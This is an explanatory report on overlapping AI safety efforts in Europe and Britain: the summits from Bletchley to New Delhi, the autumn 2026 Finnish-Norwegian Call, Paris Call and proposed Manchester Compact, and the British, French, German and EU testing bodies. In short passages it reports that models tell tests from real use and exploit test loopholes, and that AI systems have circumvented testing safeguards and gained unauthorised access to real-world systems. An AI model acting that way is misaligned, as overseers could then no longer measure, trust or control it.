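# Parallel AI safety initiatives in Europe and the UK, and the risk of fragmented international governance

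## Which AI safety efforts run side by side in Europe and the UK, and where did they come from?

Since 2023, European governments have started several efforts to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The European Union has passed the AI Act and created an office that supervises general-purpose AI models under it. Britain, France and Germany each have a public institute that tests AI models and studies their risks. National leaders have signed joint declarations, two of them in the autumn of 2026, and Britain wants a further agreement in 2027. Many states take part in more than one of these efforts, but their memberships differ, and no overall body divides the work among them.

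### What the efforts are about

These efforts all concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software or answering questions in biology, whereas a narrow one does a single job. Governments adopted the word "frontier" at the first AI safety summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, applies it to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" and to some narrow systems that could do comparable harm. The models that qualify change as the technology advances, and in June 2026 they included Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American company Anthropic that can find flaws in software.

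Developers and governments run evaluations, which are structured tests of such a model's abilities, its behaviour or the strength of its safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 summit, describes how several developers added safeguards before releasing new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report also finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so evaluations can miss a dangerous ability.

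An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa traces the idea to the concern that companies' own evaluations are not enough for a government to oversee them, so it needs outside evaluations. Britain launched the first such institute around the time of the 2023 summit, as ministers later told the UK Parliament. Its staff have tested models for chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others.

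Most commitments in this field are non-binding and rest on goodwill and reputation. At the 2023 summit, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and the government had no legal means to compel them. The AI Act, by contrast, is binding, and a company that breaks it risks a fine.

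Scholars call governance fragmented when several bodies or sets of rules have authority over the same issue and no higher authority coordinates them. In *The AI Governance Arms Race*, Raluca Csernatoni (2024) gave some idea of the extent of this fragmentation by listing twenty examples of AI governance, from ethical principles to technical standards. Only three were listed under binding law, and she feared that companies would pick and choose among the voluntary examples.

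A related term, regime complex, refers to the institutions themselves, a set of overlapping bodies that govern the same issue with none above the others. AI companies' reporting duties are a small example. Sixteen companies made safety pledges to governments in Seoul in 2024. Rachovitsa notes that many of them have since also filed reports with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, under a separate G7 code of conduct. Those that offer general-purpose models in the EU must also comply with the AI Act, and none of the three bodies can overrule the other two.

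### Declarations, institutes and laws

The European and British efforts form three layers, which differ mainly in what they can require. Leaders state shared aims in diplomatic declarations, testing institutes produce evidence about models, and laws create duties.

| Layer | Main items |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic declarations | Bletchley Declaration (2023); Seoul Declaration (2024); Paris summit statement (2025); New Delhi declaration (2026); Finnish-Norwegian Call (September 2026); Paris Call (November 2026); Manchester Compact (sought by the UK for 2027) |
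| Testing institutes | UK AISI; INESIA (France); DE-AISI (Germany); EU AI Office; the International Network that links such bodies |
| Law | EU AI Act; Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI |

The EU AI Office belongs in two rows because it can evaluate models and also enforces the Act. A country's role in one layer doesn't reliably predict its role in the next. Britain, for example, hosted the first summit and built the first institute, but it has no general AI statute. It also helped negotiate the Framework Convention, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. The treaty binds the states that ratify it, but Csernatoni doubts it will change much because it has few obligations and no robust mechanisms for reporting or enforcement, and it is unclear how far it covers national security.

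### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China and six EU member states attended, but Finland and Norway did not. The participants warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. They also agreed to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries", and accepted that approaches might differ according to national circumstances and legal frameworks. Separate national policies were therefore part of the plan from the beginning, and they led to much of what critics now call fragmentation.

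A smaller group signed the next text, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The only European countries among the ten were Britain, France, Germany and Italy, and China did not take part in the agreement. In an annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same leaders commended the new public institutes and announced their ambition to link them in a network, whose members might share information about models, monitor incidents and build evaluations together. They also wanted the institutes' technical methods to be interoperable, so they were already aware of the problem of incompatible tests.

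In Seoul, sixteen AI developers from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe made their own pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models, the UK government reported in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A February 2025 update to the government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) adds the companies that joined later. The pledge had no legal force, but Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks during 2025.

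Rachovitsa counts seven more AI safety institutes in the two years after Britain's, in the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India. The network that leaders had envisioned in Seoul formed before the end of 2024.

The summits then changed direction. France hosted the next one on 10 and 11 February 2025, called it an AI *Action* Summit and widened the agenda to innovation, jobs and the public interest. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, reported that the organisers relegated discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room, and that presentations on security threats took place in hotels around the city. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety.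 The closing *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reproduced by Digital Watch, covered only civil uses of AI.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The British government complained that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Rachovitsa instead reads Britain's refusal as the start of a move away from AI safety and towards the priorities of the new American administration.

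Her main evidence came three days later, on 14 February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, maintained that it had focused on security from the start.

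How much the institute's new name changed its work depends on the definition of "security". Rachovitsa defines security as protecting AI systems from outside attackers, and safety as covering all intended and unintended harm. By those definitions, the institute gave up most of its subject. The UK government used "security" more broadly, for any serious AI risk with consequences for national security or crime, and by that definition the core of the testing programme survived. The institute did drop questions of bias and unequal outcomes, and Rachovitsa found that it had removed references to them from its public material. The US renamed its own institute in June 2025, and the US and UK governments also proposed a new name for the International Network. The other members rejected the proposal, but the network has since dropped the word "safety" and is now called the International Network for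 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

India hosted the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and regained the broad support that Paris had lost. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations had backed the closing declaration when Daily Sabah published *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to ninety countries, including Britain, the United States, China, Russia and Norway. They agreed on very little that anyone could check. The passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", and the words "voluntary" and "non-binding" recur throughout. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that companies separately promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and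 to improve testing in languages that developers neglect. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all".

### Who may act for Europe

Britain could refuse to sign in Paris on the decision of one government. The EU needs more steps because it has only the powers its member states have given it by treaty. They have given it a large role in the single market, and the AI Act rests chiefly on that power, which lets the EU set common rules for products, including AI models sold in both Lisbon and Warsaw. National security, however, "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, so EU lawmakers left AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes outside the Act.

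Frontier AI falls on both sides of this line. A model that can find flaws in software is a commercial product under EU law, but a national cyber-defence agency will also want to examine it, perhaps using secret information that it would not share with EU institutions. This is why the Commission can supervise a model's developer while France and Germany run their own institutes, without either level overstepping its powers.

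The EU follows a formal procedure to endorse summit declarations, even when they are not binding. Before the Paris summit, the Commission told the Council, where the member governments sit, that it meant to endorse the summit's statements, and on 2 December 2024 the Council authorised it to negotiate. National delegations discussed drafts in a Council working party on three dates in January, and the Commission submitted a final version on 4 February (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The vote closed on 6 February with every delegation in favour (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2025). A year later, a revised draft of the New Delhi text went to the same working party (Council of the European Union, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026).

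Member states can still decide for themselves whether to sign a declaration. The Commission's president and the German chancellor both signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call of September 2026, but the French president was not among the first signatories. An EU signature on a declaration is therefore weak evidence of what any one member state will do.

Britain left the EU in 2020 and has no vote on its laws. The EU's AI Act is not British law, but a British company that offers its models in the EU has to follow it. Norway has never joined the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. EU market laws apply in Norway once a joint committee has added them to the EEA agreement, though Norwegian ministers have no vote when the Council adopts those laws. Norway sets its own foreign and security policy.

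### Concern rises in 2026

In the months after New Delhi, financial supervisors and security agencies joined technology ministries in worrying about frontier AI. Norway's warnings are unusually easy to follow because its central bank, Norges Bank, collected them in *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models*. The financial industry's association issued advice on 24 April 2026. The financial supervisor took up the risk on 4 May, the National Security Authority published an item about Anthropic and its Mythos model on 12 May, and the central bank followed in its own report on 10 June. The ESRB, which issued the warning in the page's title, is the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole.

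On 12 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The suspension was brief, but the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that it confirmed European fears of dependence on American models and gave Brussels a new reason to seek its own technology. The EU first responded by calling for cooperation on frontier AI, according to MLex's *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*. European governments now had two conflicting fears, that these models were dangerous and that somebody else could take them away.

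By September heads of government had taken up the subject. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A day after the launch, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that 21 countries and the European Commission supported the call. On 9 November the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and a day later the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In the same week President Macron's agenda, on the web page of the Élysée's *Declaration on key principles of European security* (2026), listed an informal European Council in Dublin on AI.

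## What do the initiatives of autumn 2026 ask for, and where do they differ?

Between 21 September and 30 November 2026, European governments led two joint texts on frontier AI, and Britain proposed a third. The Finnish-Norwegian Call asks companies to test their models before release and UN members to consider a new international institution. The Paris Call contains promises from both governments and AI companies. The Manchester Compact has no text yet, only four principles that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November. None of the three creates a legal duty, and many supporters of the September text did not sign the November one.

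### The Finnish-Norwegian Call

In mid-September the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was in close contact with foreign leaders about AI. The week before, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, had warned about how fast AI was developing. Støre said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

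That interview appeared on 16 September. The same day, Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported on the State of the Union address, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's yearly policy speech. She called for pacing the development of frontier models, meaning deliberately limiting its speed, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries.

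Five days later von der Leyen signed the Finnish-Norwegian Call, which does not ask for pacing. The Call repeats a warning from scientists and executives that development could outrun society's ability to manage the risks, but its demands concern testing, standards and institutions. A company could meet most of these demands without slowing its research.

In the text on the Finnish president's website, each of the three demands is addressed to a different group. Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators should have enough access to judge a model's risks. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. UN member states should explore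 a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers extra safeguards or consultation.

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company can require its own staff to test a model, but only lawmakers can require competing companies to do the same, and the leaders do not ask for legislation.

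The most ambitious idea is for states to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, because this would give governments an agreed moment to act before any harm occurs. But the leaders do not specify the threshold, who would decide whether a model has crossed it, or any consequence beyond the meeting. They ask UN members only to "explore" the institution that would convene the meeting.

Some campaigners wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little human involvement. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, the non-profits CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect urged governments to restrict it. Their *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) presents loss of control as one danger among several, alongside large-scale manipulation and threats to national security. Four days later, Brakel (2026) responded to the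 Finnish-Norwegian Call in *We must pressure AI companies*, writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. He also wanted immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, a subject the leaders behind the Call had not mentioned.

### The Paris Call

Seven weeks after the Finnish-Norwegian launch, President Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, although the United States did not sign the Paris Call.

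Companies signed the Paris Call but not the Finnish-Norwegian one. The version from the Dutch government contains three joint commitments, on evaluation, responsibility and early warning.

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluation, with shared technical standards and tools. They single out misuse, such as for cyber-attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous models. They agree to publish all but sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could also hold testing tools and protocols. They expect existing networks, including the International Network, to help make results comparable between countries.

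Under the heading of responsibility, governments recognise that the law needs to establish who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They will also build shutdown mechanisms that must work during training and internal use as well as after release.

The developers' shutdown promise covers only operations "within their control". A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't switch off copies that other people run. The developers acknowledge the related risk that users can remove the safeguards from such a model. They want to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open publication, but they don't commit to a particular remedy.

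The early-warning commitment is the most detailed provision on incidents in the three initiatives. Under it, companies and governments should classify incidents the same way and quickly tell one another about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. Governments also promise secure whistleblowing channels so that developers' employees can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

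Several of these promises are qualified. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits some outside testers could sign without changing anything. The signatories "recognize the value" of stronger incident reporting and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Their firmest promise is "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so a developer may face demanding standards in one signatory state and hardly any in another.

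In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The versions published by the Élysée and the Dutch government differ only in adding "verification" to that list, possibly because Canada had published an earlier draft. The addition matters little in practice, because the word does not appear again in the commitments and the signatories set up no means of checking on one another.

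### The Manchester Compact

Burnham took office in July 2026 and proposed a worldwide agreement on AI two months later, on the eve of the UN General Assembly. Britain would seek it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called Britain an "honest broker" because it has good relations with the EU, the United States and China and can draw on UK AISI's expertise. He also insisted that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI, according to *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026).

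On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament that questions the prime minister, what the agreement should achieve. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
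- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned the committee that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, had briefed him the day before, and he asked them to publish what they had written (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to the passages quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they told him that there were "no known methods" for making a model act consistently as its developers intend, and they saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could keep more capable systems safe. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could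 outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also cites their judgement that these techniques have "significant limitations".

They argued in part that companies already use AI to develop new models. They pointed out that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. The figure shows how much research OpenAI now hands to AI systems, but it doesn't show how much of that research people still direct.

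The letter is about guarantees. A model can behave as intended almost all the time without anyone being able to promise that it always will. Even so, the letter makes it hard to read the guardrail on human control as a rule. If the guardrail is a condition for building more capable models, developers would have to stop, because they can't meet it today. If it is a goal, they can continue while researchers look for better methods. Burnham's announcement is compatible with both readings.

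UK AISI may settle part of this when it publishes details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, predicts that Britain will begin its presidency by seeking agreement on technical standards for advanced AI, based on the guardrails. It compares Burnham's plan with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who used the forum to tighten financial regulation after the 2008 crisis.

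The summary also mentions a tight timetable and disagreements inside the British government. Burnham admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, and marvelled at how much more important the subject had become during his four months in office. Colleagues who knew more about technology mocked the remark on WhatsApp.

More substantive disputes had emerged by early October. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. She reported that legislators were torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms, such as damage to mental health. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued at the Labour Party's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could escape human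 control. He said the country had too little energy and too few data centres to build one, and that its copyright law was a further obstacle. He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese consulted, thought Narayan was overstating the law.

Narayan's argument is in some tension with Burnham's warning, but it helps to explain Britain's interest in an international agreement. If nobody can build such a system in Britain, the danger Burnham describes will come from laboratories abroad, which Britain can do little about alone. Burnham has since created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and this at least gives ministers a place to settle their differences.

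### Who backed which text

Twenty-four countries signed at least one of the two texts that leaders have published, and five signed both. The table combines the Finnish launch list with the Dutch list for the Paris Call.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway |
| Finnish-Norwegian Call only | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates; also the president of the European Commission |
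| Paris Call only | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom |

Official and press counts of these supporters disagree. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries for the launch of the Finnish-Norwegian Call. The launch list names 20 countries' leaders, counting Finland's president and prime minister together, plus von der Leyen, who represents no country. A day later Stanciuc counted 21 countries, which is the number of names on the list without von der Leyen's.

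Leaders of other countries can still endorse the Finnish-Norwegian Call, but the Finnish list of endorsers dates from the day of the launch and does not include any later endorsements. France, Britain and Japan were not on it. All three later signed the Paris Call, which lists the Finnish-Norwegian Call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork", but signing it did not commit them to the Finnish-Norwegian Call's demand for an international institution.

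Two published versions of the Paris declaration list different signatories. The Canadian version names six governments. The Dutch version, which the Dutch government had published by the morning of 10 November, names nine, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Stanciuc still gave the number as six that evening. The Canadian version describes the declaration as open to new endorsements, so these three probably joined late, although the Dutch version dates all nine signatures 9 November. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is missing from the Dutch version, which lists nine companies instead of ten. Neither version lists Google or Meta, and China did not sign.

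Germany and the Commission supported the Finnish-Norwegian Call but are not on the Dutch list for the Paris Call. None of the published texts explains their absence. Their absence means that France, Finland and the Netherlands have promised a common evaluation framework without the EU AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models. The three countries can contribute their own evaluations and expertise, but they cannot commit the AI Office to accept the results.

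Only Britain has so far signed the Manchester Compact, but Norway has a related agreement with Britain. On 12 November Narayan and the Norwegian digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They want UK AISI and AI Norway, a Norwegian public body, to exchange good practice in testing and evaluation and to share what they know about the risks of advanced systems. The two countries' cyber-security agencies will help with the cyber-security aspects of this work. The statement also covers computing infrastructure and AI for defence.

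The ministers also promised a dialogue about "more complementary and interoperable international AI governance", and want to identify ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to reinforce cooperation. Of all the autumn's documents, this one contains the closest thing to an acknowledgement that the initiatives might interfere with each other. But the ministers only "committed to explore" the listed areas, with available resources, and the statement creates no rights or obligations. They did not name the Finnish-Norwegian Call or the planned British agreement, or decide how one should contribute to the other.

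### Which differences are real

The three initiatives overlap a good deal, and the table sets out where they part.

| | Finnish-Norwegian Call | Paris Call | Manchester Compact (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Companies; governments and regional organisations; UN members | Governments, researchers and developers | Developers and governments |
| Testing before deployment | "Mandatory", with independent evaluation | No specific duty; developers support outside evaluation where appropriate | Independent experts can check developers; stage not specified |
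| Incident reporting | Shared reports of serious safety incidents | Companies and governments exchange reports of serious incidents and early warning signs | Developers report quickly, with openness towards the public |
| Capability thresholds | States would meet when a model crosses one; no levels named | None | None announced |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None; signatories may explore a mechanism for incidents | None announced; Britain offers UK AISI's expertise to other countries |
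| Legal force | None | None | No text yet |
| Deadline | None | None | Agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
| Follow-up | Open to more leaders; no review planned | Public repository, without a date; open to more signatories | UK AISI's standards before the Miami meeting |

The initiatives differ only in wording on human control. The Finnish-Norwegian Call asks for AI to stay under "human direction, oversight and control", Burnham wants humans always to retain control, and the Paris signatories list loss of human control among the main risks. A government could sign all three statements without contradicting itself, and Finland, Norway, Canada, Bahrain and the Netherlands have already signed two. The passages about sharing the benefits of AI are just as compatible, since they all promise wide access or public benefit without specifying who would pay for it.

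The initiatives differ in who makes the promises. Støre, Stubb and their co-signatories addressed companies that had promised them nothing. In Paris, nine or ten companies accepted tasks of their own, so a journalist or a parliament can later ask OpenAI whether its shutdown mechanism works during training. But the developers' commitments came with milder language on independent evaluation than the leaders had used in September.

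The initiatives also differ on when safeguards apply. Testing before deployment comes at the end of development, and a company might take "deployment" to mean release to customers. Yet a model can cause harm while only its developer is using it, for instance if it escapes a test environment or helps to build a successor that nobody has checked. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, and more than a dozen other organisations wrote to the US Senate asking for examinations before models "are deployed, both internally and externally". The Paris developers promised shutdown mechanisms for training and internal use. On this point the Paris Call goes further than the Finnish-Norwegian one and comes closer to addressing the danger that de Zoete and Burnikell described.

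Only the September signatories raised the prospect of a new institution and of meetings at capability thresholds. This is the largest gap between the initiatives, even though the signatories only said "explore". Governments could use a common evaluation framework to learn what a model can do, but they would still have to agree on when they must meet and what to do if a developer refuses to cooperate. France and Britain have not signed a text that mentions either a new institution or threshold meetings, while Germany and the Commission have.

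The three proposals for incident reporting are meant for different readers. Burnham wants the public to hear about risks, whereas the Paris signatories describe an exchange between companies and governments. Confidential reports may contain more detail, since a company will hesitate to publish a weakness that attackers could use. Public reports let outsiders judge whether anyone responded. A single system could do both if governments published summaries of the confidential reports, so this difference seems easy to resolve.

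Some of the remaining gaps may not reflect disagreement. Only the Paris Call mentions liability for large-scale damage, whistleblower protection and the removal of safeguards, but the Finnish-Norwegian Call is about a page long and could not cover everything. Nothing suggests that Germany or Spain would object to protecting whistleblowers.

### The objection that the Paris Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, the French group behind the September statement on recursive self-improvement, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc, who reported the criticism, noted that the signatories had not agreed on shared limits to risk. A company faces no penalty for breaking a promise, and because the promises contain no limits, it may be hard to establish that a company has broken one.

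AI Safety Connect issued the September statement with CeSIA, but the Canadian version of the Paris Call lists it as a supporter, along with the French research institute Ifri and two safety organisations, SaferAI and Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Groups that wanted the same limits in September therefore responded differently in November to a text that lacked those limits.

Macron defended the approach on the day of the meeting. He claimed that everyone had committed to independent evaluation, sharing alerts and developer responsibility, and he wanted each participant's commitment to guarantee security. There is a practical argument for relying on such promises. The United States has not signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have, so their promises cover research in American laboratories that no European inspector can enter. Governments can also agree on such a text in one day, while a law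 takes years. And a promise that covers training and internal use gives later lawmakers a starting point.

ARI and its allies accept part of this argument. They called recent voluntary commitments "a step forward", but added that these go only as far as companies allow. They wanted the US Senate to authorise binding standards and require independent audits. This is a more direct way to regulate the most important companies than any open to the Paris signatories, but it depends on a legislature where European governments have no vote.

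Many companies published the safety frameworks that they had promised in Seoul, but most of the developers that had promised at Bletchley to give access for testing had still not done so months later. These are only two cases, but they suggest that companies find it easier to publish documents than to give outsiders access. The Paris Call contains promises of both kinds, and companies will probably keep those on disclosure and the repository more readily than the one on independent evaluation, which is also the most hedged.

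## What do the national AI safety institutes do, and how much of their work is duplicated?

The British, French and German institutes and the EU AI Office have overlapping mandates, but there was little sign in 2026 that they duplicated each other's testing. That spring, UK AISI was the only one of the four known to have examined Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed European banks and security agencies. The duplication among European authorities was mostly in their requests for access to the model.

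### Three institutes and a regulator

UK AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, often before their release. By the spring of 2026 it had tested more than 30 and employed over 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of DSIT, the science and technology ministry that then housed it. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK institute has £66 million a year and priority access to computing power, and pays more than the rest of the civil service. In July 2026 Burnham's government announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* places it there alongside AI strategy and the civil service's own use of AI.

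The AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests in areas that matter for national security and public safety. The institute also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so other testers don't have to write their own.

Wählisch (2026) explains in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that UK AISI can discover a dangerous ability in a model but can't make the developer strengthen its safeguards or delay a release. He also sees an incentive for institutes to soften their criticism, because one that criticises a developer too sharply may lose access to its next model. He adds that the developer can cite the government's tests in its own reports without revealing the results.

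France announced INESIA in early 2025 to coordinate national work on AI security. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, helped create it, according to the news site ActuIA. INESIA coordinates work across agencies that have their own experts, so even a precise count of its own staff would be a poor guide to how much testing France can do.

The Commission created the EU AI Office in 2024, but it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. The office started with an enforcement team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. That figure covers only enforcement, so it isn't directly comparable with the size of UK AISI's technical staff. Mythos eventually went to ENISA, a separate EU cybersecurity agency based in Greece.

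Germany was the last to set up an institute. Its National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to found DE-AISI, two years after Germany promised in Seoul to support such institutes. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, wanted leading experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos, according to Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*. For now DE-AISI is a "virtual" institute that draws on two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates markets such as telecoms and energy, covers safety. The digital ministry confirmed in early August that this arrangement was already working, and the government formally announced the institute on 31 August.

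| | UK AISI | INESIA | DE-AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | November 2023 | Announced in early 2025 | Decision of 8 June 2026; announced 31 August 2026 | 2024 |
| Responsible body | Cabinet Office (move announced July 2026) | French government; ANSSI takes part | Digital and interior ministries | European Commission |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff (spring 2026) | Not known | Draws on BSI and BNetzA (August 2026) | 36 in the enforcement team (August 2026) |
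| Annual budget | £66 million (as reported in August 2026) | Not known | Undecided; proposals from €60 million to at least €75 million (August 2026) | Not known |
| Role towards developers | Tests by agreement; cannot compel | Coordinates national work | Scientific; no regulatory powers | Can enforce the AI Act (since 2 August 2026) |

### What Germany still has to decide

The June decision was mainly about what advanced models mean for German cybersecurity. Under the August announcement, the institute will assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and a second phase will add subjects and staff. The scope of that phase is disputed. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants the institute to study only the gravest threats from frontier models. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces,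 hospitals and policing.

Pralle and colleagues worry less about how the question is settled than about how long it stays open. A developer that shares an unreleased model with the institute wants to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or with a body that may later become more like a regulator. They also argue that the institute should look beyond general-purpose models, for example at genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences and might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The AI Office focuses on general-purpose models, so a German institute would add to its work in this area rather than duplicate it.

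Pay is a more practical obstacle. A German rule, the *Besserstellungsverbot*, stops federally funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Pralle and colleagues cite a payroll company's estimate that pay for AI safety specialists has risen 45 per cent since 2023. They propose setting up DE-AISI as a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, Germany's agency for high-risk innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to exceed that limit when there are compelling reasons, and carry 30 per cent of its yearly federal funding into later years.

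The company form alone would not achieve this, because both of SPRIND's freedoms come from its special law. Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) also calls for legislation to lift the pay limit and, in the medium term, to make access to classified information possible. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term legal structure.

Berlin hosts the first phase of DE-AISI, close to the ministries the institute will advise, but the location of the second phase is not settled. Saarland and Bavaria both campaigned for the institute, and Saarland's premier offered help with the rent. Saarland's economics minister has since announced that the state will try again for the second phase, so the new institute could end up split between two cities.

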